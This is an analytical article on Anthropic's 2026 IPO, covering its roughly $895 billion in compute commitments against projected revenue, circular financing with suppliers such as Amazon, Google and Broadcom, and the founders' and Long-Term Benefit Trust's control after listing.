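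The exit clause would save Anthropic a lot of money in a slump, because it could leave both agreements by the end of May 2027. But SpaceX has the same right, and it sells competing AI models. SpaceX told the SEC in June that it could easily find other customers for the chips or use them itself, and Elon Musk wrote that the short contract term had been SpaceX's idea. Losing SpaceX on three months' notice could leave Anthropic unable to serve some customers. Anthropic brings in about a third of SpaceX's revenue, though, so SpaceX has little reason to leave unless someone else offers more.

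### What Anthropic could cancel, delay or resell

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion either depends on conditions or falls under contracts that a party can already terminate. The other $681.6 billion, or 76%, is firmer. In the September draft, Anthropic described a similar share, about 80% of $518 billion, as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

Anthropic can't simply decide to save the $213.8 billion, because many of the conditions apply to the supplier. Lambda has to lease a building, or $34.9 billion of its contract ends. Nscale has to use its best efforts to find financing. If these companies fail, Anthropic keeps its money but doesn't get the compute, possibly in a year when it badly needs the capacity. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the conditional amount before October 2027, so nearly all of this capacity would arrive after SpaceX could have left.

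Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that depend entirely on AI data centres, and predicted that many of the smaller ones would fail or merge. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX competes with them. But Anthropic added a warning to the November filing that if its suppliers can't borrow, they might deliver capacity late, charge more for it or not deliver it at all.

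When a data centre is delivered late, payment also starts later, because a cloud company can charge for it only once it is running. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chip capacity it rents from others was behind schedule.

Anthropic might also be able to rent out capacity it didn't need, as SpaceX did with Colossus, if its contracts allow this. The rent it could charge would depend on why the capacity was spare. If Anthropic had lost its customers to OpenAI, OpenAI might well want the chips. But if demand had fallen everywhere, many companies would be trying to rent out chips at the same time.

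### Customers who have promised much less

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue and had committed about 83 times that amount to its suppliers. Contracted revenue would have to grow more than sixfold to cover even the $69.8 billion due in the first year.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger. A supermarket chain may sign 20-year leases without any contracted sales, and landlords accept this because people keep buying food. But supermarkets have decades of sales figures. Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so most of the demand behind its commitments was less than a year old, and many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

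Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments, but that it expects revenue growth to slow.

### How fast revenue has to grow

Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67.8 billion a year. A simple way to compare this with the commitments is to spread them evenly:

$895.4 billion ÷ 10 years = $89.5 billion a year

$895.4 billion ÷ 20 years = $44.8 billion a year.

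Over 10 years the payments would be 132% of that revenue, and over 20 years 66%. Anthropic also has to pay for everything else, however. It spent 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter and 48% in the second. If it wants to keep to 58%, a yearly payment of $89.5 billion needs revenue of

$89.5 billion ÷ 0.58 ≈ $154 billion.

The actual schedule looks quite different from either even spread. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. That gives these yearly averages:

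| Period | Payments a year | Share of third-quarter revenue, annualised | Revenue needed if compute takes 58% | Revenue needed if compute takes 48% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over 20 years | $45 billion | 66% | $77 billion | $93 billion |
| Even spread over 10 years | $90 billion | 132% | $154 billion | $187 billion |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70 billion | 103% | $120 billion | $145 billion |
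| October 2027 to December 2030 | $116 billion | 171% | $200 billion | $242 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $30 billion | 44% | $51 billion | $62 billion |

In the years that matter most, Anthropic will have to pay about 2.6 times the annual average over 20 years. That average makes it look as if Anthropic could already afford its commitments. Payments probably also rise within those years. One table in the prospectus shows obligations rising from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028, excluding leases that have not started and the newest contracts.

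Anthropic's revenue has to grow by about 45% a year from its third-quarter level to average $200 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. To limit compute to 48% of revenue, it needs to grow by about 54% a year. Both rates would be well below its recent pace, since revenue rose 47% in the third quarter alone.

Growth of 45% a year would take revenue to about $290 billion in 2030. That is within the base case of Rolfes's PitchBook note and a little below the $315 billion required for a $1.5 trillion valuation on the assumptions used earlier. So anyone who thought the IPO price was fair was already expecting enough revenue to pay the suppliers. But those assumptions also included Anthropic keeping 30% of its revenue as profit. If compute costs 58% of revenue, that profit would leave only 12% for staff, sales, taxes and everything else, so compute's share would also have to fall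 to justify the price.

Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's revenue over the four quarters after September would be $193.6 billion if it kept growing at the third quarter's rate, but only $81.7 billion if growth kept slowing sharply. Scheduled payments would take 36% of revenue in the faster case and 85% in the slower one.

### If growth stops

If revenue instead stayed at $67.8 billion a year and Anthropic paid everything on schedule, it would be about $20 billion short in the first year and $67 billion short each year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, or roughly $237 billion altogether. This assumes that running costs other than compute, pay in shares and donations stay at their third-quarter level of about $4.5 billion, or $18 billion a year.

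Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its IPO, which was larger than first offered, raised about $92 billion before fees from the sale of about 1.1 billion new shares at $83 each, including those sold under the underwriters' option. With the combined total of about $224 billion, Anthropic would reach the end of 2030 about $13 billion short. Its unused $14.8 billion credit line would just cover the shortfall, and the separate $26 billion share placement planned alongside the IPO would also be enough. Scheduled payments are much lower from 2031.

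Anthropic could thus probably survive four years without growth, but by then it would have spent nearly all its shareholders' cash on capacity it didn't need. If revenue instead dropped by a quarter and stayed there, the cash would run out around the end of 2029.

These sums assume that Anthropic signs no new contracts and ends its SpaceX contract in the spring of 2027. They also include conditional contracts, so Anthropic would owe less if any of those fall through.

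### Anthropic's defence

*Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance". Anthropic argues mainly that demand for advanced AI will exceed supply, so the amount of compute available will limit how much it can sell. On this view, a company that waits for orders before booking capacity will have nothing to offer, and its customers will go elsewhere.

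Anthropic's expensive short-term purchases in the third quarter support this. At least in the autumn of 2026, its costly mistake was buying too little compute.

Dario Amodei has described the opposite risk. At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, he said that Anthropic plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its revenue forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. In February, Fortune (2026) reported his complaint that some rivals were "YOLOing" (gambling recklessly) on compute without understanding the risk.

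However, Amodei made his remarks before Anthropic signed its current contracts with Google (March 2026), Amazon (April) and SpaceX (from May onwards). Revenue also grew far more than expected in those months, so the low-growth forecast may have risen too. Anthropic has not published that forecast, so investors can't check whether $900 billion still fits the rule.

Anthropic also said in October that it earned more than two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. This was true in the second quarter, when the figure was $2.08. It fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, when compute was 58% of revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

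The ratio leaves out all costs other than compute. In the third quarter these other costs came to 45 cents per dollar of revenue, including 12 cents for the donation charge. Together with 58 cents for compute, they exceeded revenue and produced the operating loss. The revenue in the ratio includes the share of sales that cloud companies keep when customers buy Claude through their marketplaces.

Anthropic ordered its current compute at a time when it expected much lower sales. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025 and only 55% of its revenue a year later. Anthropic says this is because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had already booked. If revenue falls short instead, compute takes up a larger share of it. Had third-quarter revenue been a quarter lower with the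 same compute bill, Anthropic would have earned $1.29 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute.

A better point in Anthropic's favour is that its existing models evidently earn far more than they cost to run. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts total compute spending for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with less than a third going to serving customers. That total is consistent with Zinner's figure of 55% of revenue, so Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research alone is probably too high.

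But doing less research would save little money in a bad year. Anthropic has already promised to pay for the capacity, so it would still owe the money if it cancelled a training run. It could use those chips to serve more customers instead, but that would only help if there were enough demand.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance the plans. In November 2025, when its run-rate revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion American infrastructure programme. The research group Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt linked to it, and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's growth.

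### The critics' case

The commitments are mostly fixed in dollars, but token prices can change. If Anthropic had to cut its prices by 40%, it would need to sell 67% more tokens to keep revenue the same. Sales may grow that much, because customers use cheaper models more, and more efficient models can produce more tokens on the same chips. Price cuts become dangerous when prices fall faster than Anthropic's cost per token, for example because a competitor is willing to lose money.

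Alex Brunicki, of the venture firm Backed VC, told Fortune (2026) in August that companies could build specialised models for their own industries on cheap open-source ones, which could limit Anthropic's share of even a very large market. Many office tasks don't need the best available model. Anthropic has fixed compute payments, so it has less room to match falling prices than a company that buys compute as it needs it.

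A related risk is that the chips become obsolete while Anthropic is still paying for them. Chip makers release better products every year or two, so a chip leased for five years may end up several generations behind. A competitor that signs its contracts later could then offer the same service for less.

Anthropic has reduced this risk for its own data centres by securing the buildings and power early but delaying chip orders until "our specific compute needs are more certain". A building with a large power supply should stay useful through several generations of chips. The Broadcom leases, however, are for particular chips, and Anthropic can't cancel them. The cloud contracts fall somewhere in between, because they oblige Anthropic to spend a certain sum, but their terms determine how much newer hardware it gets for the money.

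The broadest criticism concerns the whole industry, where investment has far exceeded revenue from AI. The IMF counted $1.4 trillion of promised future purchases in 14 deals between AI companies. If the buyers spend 58% of their revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, they would need about $2.4 trillion of sales over the life of those contracts. That money has to come from businesses and consumers outside the industry. Yet in October an economist at the investment firm Apollo saw no broad financial return from AI outside the technology giants, according to a Radar Digital headline.

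Comparing all AI investment with the sales of companies like Anthropic overstates the gap, though. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), most of the world's AI chips were still doing other work in May 2026. Google and Meta, for instance, use AI to choose advertisements and recommend videos, and the resulting revenue isn't counted as sales of AI models.

Epoch AI expects Anthropic and OpenAI to take a much larger share of AI chips over the next few years, so they can keep growing for a while even if total investment slows. Once they use most of the supply, continuing to grow at that pace would require what Epoch AI calls "an economic transformation". Anthropic's largest scheduled payments, from late 2027 to 2030, may come at about that time.

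## Suppliers who are also investors

Several of the companies that Anthropic has promised to pay for compute also own part of it. Critics call this circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. The supplier reports higher sales, although its own cash helped to pay for them. Amazon owns more of Anthropic than any other supplier, and its accounts show most clearly how this works.

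### Amazon's loop

Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in 2026, in addition to its $8 billion of convertible notes. None of this counted as an expense, because Amazon exchanged the cash for a claim on Anthropic.

Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over the ten years to April 2036, an average of $11 billion a year. Amazon records these payments as revenue of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon's $13 billion investment in Anthropic equals about 12% of the $110 billion.

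Amazon also books a gain when other investors pay more for Anthropic's shares. It holds part of its stake as preferred stock and updates the value when a new funding round sets a price. In the first quarter of 2026, when a round valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Amazon raised the value of its private-company stock by $12.3 billion, mostly because of Anthropic. Amazon (2026) reported a total gain on Anthropic of $16.8 billion before tax that quarter. The other $4.5 billion probably came from converting some of the notes into stock.

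The May round, at $965 billion, had a much bigger effect. For the second quarter Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other income, "primarily from our investments in Anthropic", almost twice its operating income of $27.5 billion. Anthropic had no new round in the third quarter, and the adjustment to the preferred stock shrank to $39 million.

The loop therefore adds much more to Amazon's profits than to its sales. AWS had a revenue run rate of $184 billion in the third quarter, according to Amazon (2026), so Anthropic's average payment of $11 billion a year is about 6% of it. But over the first nine months of the year, Amazon's gains on Anthropic came to as much as $70 billion, compared with $79.5 billion of operating income. In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) estimates that Amazon's shares cost 21 times its reported profit but close to 40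 times its profit from operations.

The gains are non-cash and partly based on estimates. Cape Fear Advisors compared Amazon's and Anthropic's accounts and found that, at the end of September, Amazon valued its remaining notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. The IPO price put their value at $152.8 billion, above both estimates.

After the IPO, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's existing shares. It also held notes that will eventually convert into about 1.55 billion more shares, though an ownership cap stops it from converting them all at once. At $83 a share, Amazon's shares and notes were worth about $289 billion, 22 times what it had put in. Google owned 13.4%, worth about $147 billion. The Milwaukee Sun correctly put each stake at more than $100 billion, but that figure is far too low for Amazon when its notes are included.

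Google's loop looks much like Amazon's. Its parent, Alphabet, has also booked large gains, which Baker puts at $77 billion for Anthropic and SpaceX together, about a third of Alphabet's earnings over the past year.

Both companies can also put in more money as the business grows. Amazon offers Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers more compute. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. That is sensible for Google, but Anthropic might lose the money in a year when sales disappoint and it needs cash.

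### The $26 billion private sale

Seven suppliers bought more stock on the day the IPO closed. Anthropic sold them 313,253,007 non-voting shares at the IPO price of $83, for about $26.0 billion. The private sale brought in 22% of the new money Anthropic raised that day.

The suppliers had committed to invest fixed sums before the share price was known, so a higher price meant they received fewer shares. Anthropic paid the banks no fee on these shares, which saved it about $176 million. The suppliers were not bound by a lock-up, although the law restricts the resale of unregistered shares.

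The table sets each purchase against the latest figure for what Anthropic expects to pay that company.

| Buyer | Shares bought | Anthropic's expected spending | Purchase as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | at least $121.3 billion | 8% |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | mostly indirect, through cloud companies | |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | more than $20 billion | up to 13% |
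| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | about $125.2 billion | 1% |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | at least $47.2 billion | 2% |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | indirect, for memory chips | |
| TSMC | $0.5 billion | indirect, for making chips | |

The seven suppliers that are also investors paid $26 billion for their Anthropic shares. Anthropic expects to pay the four with known figures at least $314 billion, twelve times that amount. The $26 billion would cover less than five months of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes all its suppliers in the year to September 2027, so most of the money for these contracts has to come from customers, other investors or lenders.

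The sale is also weaker evidence of new enthusiasm than it appears, because most of the investment came from earlier deals, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Google was exercising an option it had received with notes it agreed to buy in 2026. AMD was meeting half of a $5 billion commitment attached to its July supply contract, which lets Anthropic buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's chips (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026). Nvidia was probably making the investment of up to $10 billion that it had said in 2025 it might make. The other four companies invested only $3.5 billion.

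Nvidia bought 0.91% of Anthropic, and Microsoft bought less than 0.1%. Both paid the public price, so they began with no gain on these shares.

### Chips bought by a special company

Suppliers can also support a customer without buying its stock. In the clearest example, Anthropic leases Google's AI chips from AI XPV Platform, a company created only for this deal. AI XPV borrows from investors to buy the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The debt is on AI XPV's balance sheet, but AI XPV relies on Anthropic's payments to repay it.

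Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with its rival Blackstone and several banks. They committed $34.5 billion of debt. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, also reports about $800 million of equity, which Apollo holds. Broadcom, which designs the chips with Google, guarantees most of the debt.

The deal closed in June 2026, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. Epoch AI says the lenders pay AI XPV in about 16 instalments as the chips arrive, with some $24 billion due by the summer of 2027.

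The debt has three layers. Banks lent $6 billion at one percentage point above the interest rate on US government bonds, and other investors lent $24 billion at 5.75%. Broadcom supports both of these senior layers with a guarantee. The remaining $4.5 billion is junior debt without that guarantee, and it pays 8.5%. The 2.75-point gap between the junior debt and the $24 billion layer shows that lenders saw a real risk of Anthropic not paying, but it also reflects that junior lenders are repaid only after senior ones.

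If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the chips sold. If the chips were sold with the full $34.5 billion outstanding, the losses would fall as follows, depending on the sale price.

| Chips sell for | Apollo's equity loses | Junior lenders lose | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion | nothing | nothing |
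| $15 billion | $0.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $15 billion | nothing |
| nothing | $0.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $1 billion |

Broadcom would pay at most $29 billion, the limit it gave in its June quarterly report. Actual losses should be smaller than the table shows, because each payment Anthropic makes reduces the debt. But nobody knows what used AI chips would sell for, especially in a slump. Broadcom would also lose one of its largest customers in the same year it had to pay the guarantee.

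Google gives similar support to data centres. Developers at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build capacity that the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic. Google promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. In return for its support at one site, Google received the right to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf.

Under a later lease, Anthropic rents chips from Broadcom itself for about $125.2 billion over five years and can borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom towards the rent. Rijo reports that the loan carries 9% interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash. If it borrowed the full $42 billion and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

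Broadcom would lend Anthropic as much as a third of the rent it collects from the company, a clear case of circular financing. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the loan could create conflicts of interest, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026).

### The critics

Nigel Green, who runs the financial advice firm deVere Group, warned in October that the IPO would pass this loop on to ordinary investors (Gibson, 2026, *Anthropic's $2trn IPO puts AI's circular money machine on trial*). Before the IPO, most of the people exposed to Anthropic were professionals who had negotiated their own terms.

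Scherer (2026) argued in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* that circular deals make it hard to assess AI companies' finances accurately, and that workers, small investors and retirees would bear the losses. But the SEC's review covers only disclosure. Anthropic had disclosed the main contracts, and the SEC let the sale go ahead 16 days later.

Baker's complaint was about the suppliers' sales and profits. Amazon and Alphabet supply part of the money Anthropic spends with them. They also help Anthropic indirectly, because an investment from such a large company reassures other investors. Baker sees nothing wrong with a company investing in a promising customer, but thinks investors should look at the suppliers' profits without the investment gains.

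Scherer's claim that the links are hard to see is better supported. Cape Fear Advisors counted 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and data centre hosts, and found that both sides named each other in only four. Alphabet's filings mention a $20 billion commitment to "a private company". In the spring, Google's cloud business reported $462.3 billion of contracted future revenue without saying how much came from Anthropic. Anthropic's current minimum commitment equals about a quarter of that amount. An Alphabet shareholder could easily have missed how much depended on one customer.

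The sections of Anthropic's prospectus on large shareholders and related parties cover only holders of voting shares, so they leave out Amazon and Google, whose shares mostly carry no votes. Both companies appear elsewhere in the document, but readers have to connect each company's contracts with its stake themselves.

Losses could also spread beyond the suppliers. As Global Data Center Hub points out, the capacity Anthropic leases is on other companies' balance sheets. Those companies borrow on the strength of Anthropic's promise to pay, and some of their lenders invest other people's savings. Apollo, for example, bought some of AI XPV's senior notes and owns the life insurer Athene.

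### The replies

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from outside customers. Its five largest customers bring in about a quarter of it, and it is very unlikely that all five are suppliers. Even if they were, the other three quarters or so would still come from thousands of smaller customers. For comparison, OpenAI received about 9% of its 2025 revenue from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank.

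Rolfes estimated that "real" revenue, which excludes the cloud companies' share and sales to Amazon and Google, would be about 70% to 80% of the total expected for 2026. But some of the outside customers are start-ups that depend on venture capital, and their spending could disappear if the investment boom ends.

Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of customer revenue on compute in the third quarter, so it didn't need its suppliers' cash to pay their bills for that quarter. This is the best evidence against the idea that suppliers create Anthropic's business by giving it the money it spends on their compute. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic can cover the payments due from 2027 to 2030 without that cash, because they are far larger than any it has made so far.

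Supplier investment is also an old practice. General Motors set up a finance company in 1919 to lend to people buying its cars, and aircraft makers have long helped airlines pay for planes. A supplier often knows a customer's prospects better than a bank does. Loans from suppliers work well when the buyer can repay them from ordinary income.

Anthropic is using its chips, too, and ran short of them in the third quarter. But Downing showed that most of its compute spending goes to research, which brings in money only if the next models sell, so chips that are in use can still be a bad investment.

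### Lucent and the figures to watch

Critics often compare these deals with the telecoms boom of around 2000. By late 2000, Lucent, then the largest American maker of telephone equipment, had promised its customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of Lucent's yearly revenue. In 1998 it had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telephone company that had never made a profit, largely so that Winstar could buy Lucent's equipment and services.

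Lucent reported the sales while its customers built their networks. When investors stopped funding new telephone companies, many of those companies could no longer pay. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Lucent lost hundreds of millions of dollars on its loans, as well as the sales that those loans had supported. Its revenue fell by more than two thirds between 2000 and 2003.

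Winstar depended on new financing to pay Lucent, whereas Anthropic's revenue currently covers its compute costs. The ratio of compute costs to revenue is therefore worth watching, because if it rises above 100%, as it did in 2025, Anthropic will again need investors' money to pay its suppliers. The share of that money that comes from the suppliers themselves also matters, as does the share of compute that serves paying customers.

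Amazon has invested $13 billion of cash in Anthropic, less than 2% of Amazon's yearly sales. If Anthropic collapsed, Amazon would lose enormous paper gains and some future revenue, but this would hardly threaten the company.

Broadcom is much more exposed. Its guarantee of up to $29 billion, loan of up to $42 billion and $1 billion of stock total as much as $72 billion. Broadcom's revenue in its 2025 financial year was about $64 billion, so it could have more than a year's sales at risk on one customer. By the same measure, Lucent had only about a quarter of a year's sales at risk, spread over many customers. Broadcom is very profitable and its exposure may never come near the $72 billion maximum, but of all the suppliers' arrangements with Anthropic, Broadcom's is the most like Lucent's.

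The danger will depend largely on how much of the $42 billion loan Anthropic draws. The IPO and the private sale left it with roughly $250 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it has little reason to borrow at 9% soon. If it starts borrowing heavily, its customers' payments probably no longer cover its rent.

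## Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic's existing shares, but most of those shares carry no vote. People who bought stock in the IPO can vote, but they can't outvote the seven founders, who hold a majority of the votes on nearly every shareholder matter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, has the right to choose most of the board, not the founders.

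### Five classes of shares

The table combines information from the cover of Anthropic's October prospectus with details from Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) and from Rijo. "General votes" are votes on matters put to all voting shareholders, including the election of directors the Trust doesn't choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake | How it can change or end |
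|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public, founders and other investors | one per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | yes | does not convert |
| N | mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | none, unless the law requires one | same as Class A | generally becomes Class A when sold to an outsider |
| F | a company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | none | ends once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
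| T | the Trust (one share) | elects and removes the board majority | none | no expiry date |
| E | employees other than the founders | certain limited matters | none | a holder loses it by joining a competitor |

Class N shares, including those from the $26 billion private sale, gain votes when a supplier sells them to an outsider. Class A's combined vote stays at 49.9%, so each existing Class A share then carries slightly less voting power.

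The founders' company, Founder LLC, belongs to Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of the seven can control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 but is not a member. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders decide the matter.

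Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, for a total of about 1.7 billion, or roughly a tenth of the company on a fully diluted count. These shares bring the founders' voting power somewhat above 50.1%. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements the charities can't revoke. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but they can keep control with much smaller stakes. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the Class F vote.

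### Who chooses the board majority

Anthropic's board has seven seats. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reads the final prospectus as saying that the Trust fills four and the general vote, which the founders win, fills three. But for one of the Trust's four seats, the Trust nominates the director and the board's nominating committee has to agree to any appointment or removal. The founders will probably control that committee, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

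The Trust can fill three seats on its own, the founders can fill three, and both must agree on the seventh. Suppose the Trust wanted to replace Dario Amodei as chief executive against the founders' wishes. Its three directors would need a fourth vote, and the only likely source is the seventh director, whom the founders' committee had also approved. That director might well side with the Trust, since the founders couldn't remove them without the Trust's agreement. But the Trust can't count on that vote, so headlines saying that it "controls" the board go too far.

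An empty board seat also helps the founders. The director Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left the Trust with three directors: Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug maker Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties on the board. If the new charter kept that rule, the founders would win any 3–3 split until the Trust and the committee agreed on a seventh director.

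Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", meaning that one holder has most of the power to elect directors. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee. As a member, she can help decide whom the Trust can appoint.

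### Who could sell the company

Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where a merger generally needs approval from the board and then from shareholders holding a majority of the votes. If the Trust's directors favoured a sale and the founders opposed it, the board might approve it by four votes to three, but the founders would defeat it with their 50.1% of the shareholder vote. If the founders wanted to sell and the Trust objected, the founders would need the support of four directors before they could win the shareholder vote. The Trust could block the sale only if the seventh director agreed with its other three.

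Public shareholders can't force or block a sale of the company unless the founders disagree. A hostile bidder who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general votes, and the Class F and Class T shares, which carry control of the company, are not for sale.

The Trust would at least hear of a sale in time to act. According to loops, the charter before the IPO required advance notice to the Trust of certain steps, including a transfer of most of the company's shares or of a sufficiently capable AI model. The prospectus indicates that the Trust can stop company decisions only indirectly, although *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a Wall Street Journal article published in German in Bilanz (2026), reports that it can stop them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing gives the trustees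 no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and choose directors who might stop a decision.

### Who could change or abolish the Trust

In 2023 Anthropic said that sufficiently large supermajorities of its shareholders could change the Long-Term Benefit Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the thresholds. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic had therefore not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

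In a later post, loops found no provision in Anthropic's pre-IPO charter for overriding the trustees. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several share classes. From this, loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was still private, and called on Anthropic to publish it. Anthropic did so on 26 October, when it filed its trust and founder agreements as exhibits to the prospectus.

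After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz wrote that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The prospectus's cover contradicts the broadest version of this claim. It gives the Trust general authority to elect and remove its own directors, so the founders and employees can't simply outvote the Trust in an ordinary board election.

A narrower version, in which the founders can change the Trust if the employees agree, is plausible. The cover gives employees votes on "certain limited matters" without listing them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that employee stock would break ties on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes the Class E votes as covering specified protections. But all this would also fit a rule that only lets employees veto changes, which would make the Trust safer.

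If Kevin Frazier is right, the founders can't change Anthropic's governance structure by themselves. Frazier directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas and discusses the structure in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), which reports that changing it would take substantial agreement among several parties.

The Class F share may nonetheless have made a supermajority easier to reach. Suppose the threshold were two thirds of all general votes, an invented figure. The founders would start with 50.1% and need another

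66.7% − 50.1% = 16.6%,

which is a third of the Class A votes, some of which they own. With only the votes from their ordinary shares, they would have had to persuade far more investors. This sum assumes that Class F votes count towards the threshold. If the Class A holders have to approve a change separately, the founders' special share gives them no such advantage.

### The trustees

Four of the Trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic filed its prospectus, according to Lichtenberg.

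- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine heads a think tank on national security, the Center for a New American Security, and used to be a foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October. He shared in the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

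The four trustees have experience in public health, foreign policy, economics and science. Anthropic's prospectus also lists AI safety among the trustees' intended areas of expertise, but none of the four became known for work in that field. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, was a trustee until 2024. In September 2026 he joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That is a fair description of its members, although people who don't specialise in AI safety can also recognise a reckless decision. A former central banker, for example, knows a good deal about resisting market pressure. But trustees who can't judge technical evidence about a model themselves will depend on others to explain it, and many of the best-informed people work for Anthropic.

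The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. Weinberg, a reporter at The Information, wrote in August that they earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, receive no shares and often attend board meetings. Receiving no shares removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though a trustee might still hesitate to risk a well-paid position.

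### What public benefit status requires

According to its prospectus, Anthropic's purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must balance this purpose against the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects, and none of the three automatically comes first.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, illustrated the difference for Ortutay with Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Gadinis thinks Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had considered him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh the effect on the public before accepting such an offer.

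Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce this balancing duty. In a listed company, they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the IPO price, 2% of Anthropic was worth more than $20 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies. That amount would have bought about 24,100 shares, which is within reach of a wealthy individual or small fund. Users of Claude, workers who lose their jobs to AI and members of the public can't sue to enforce the duty unless they own enough stock.

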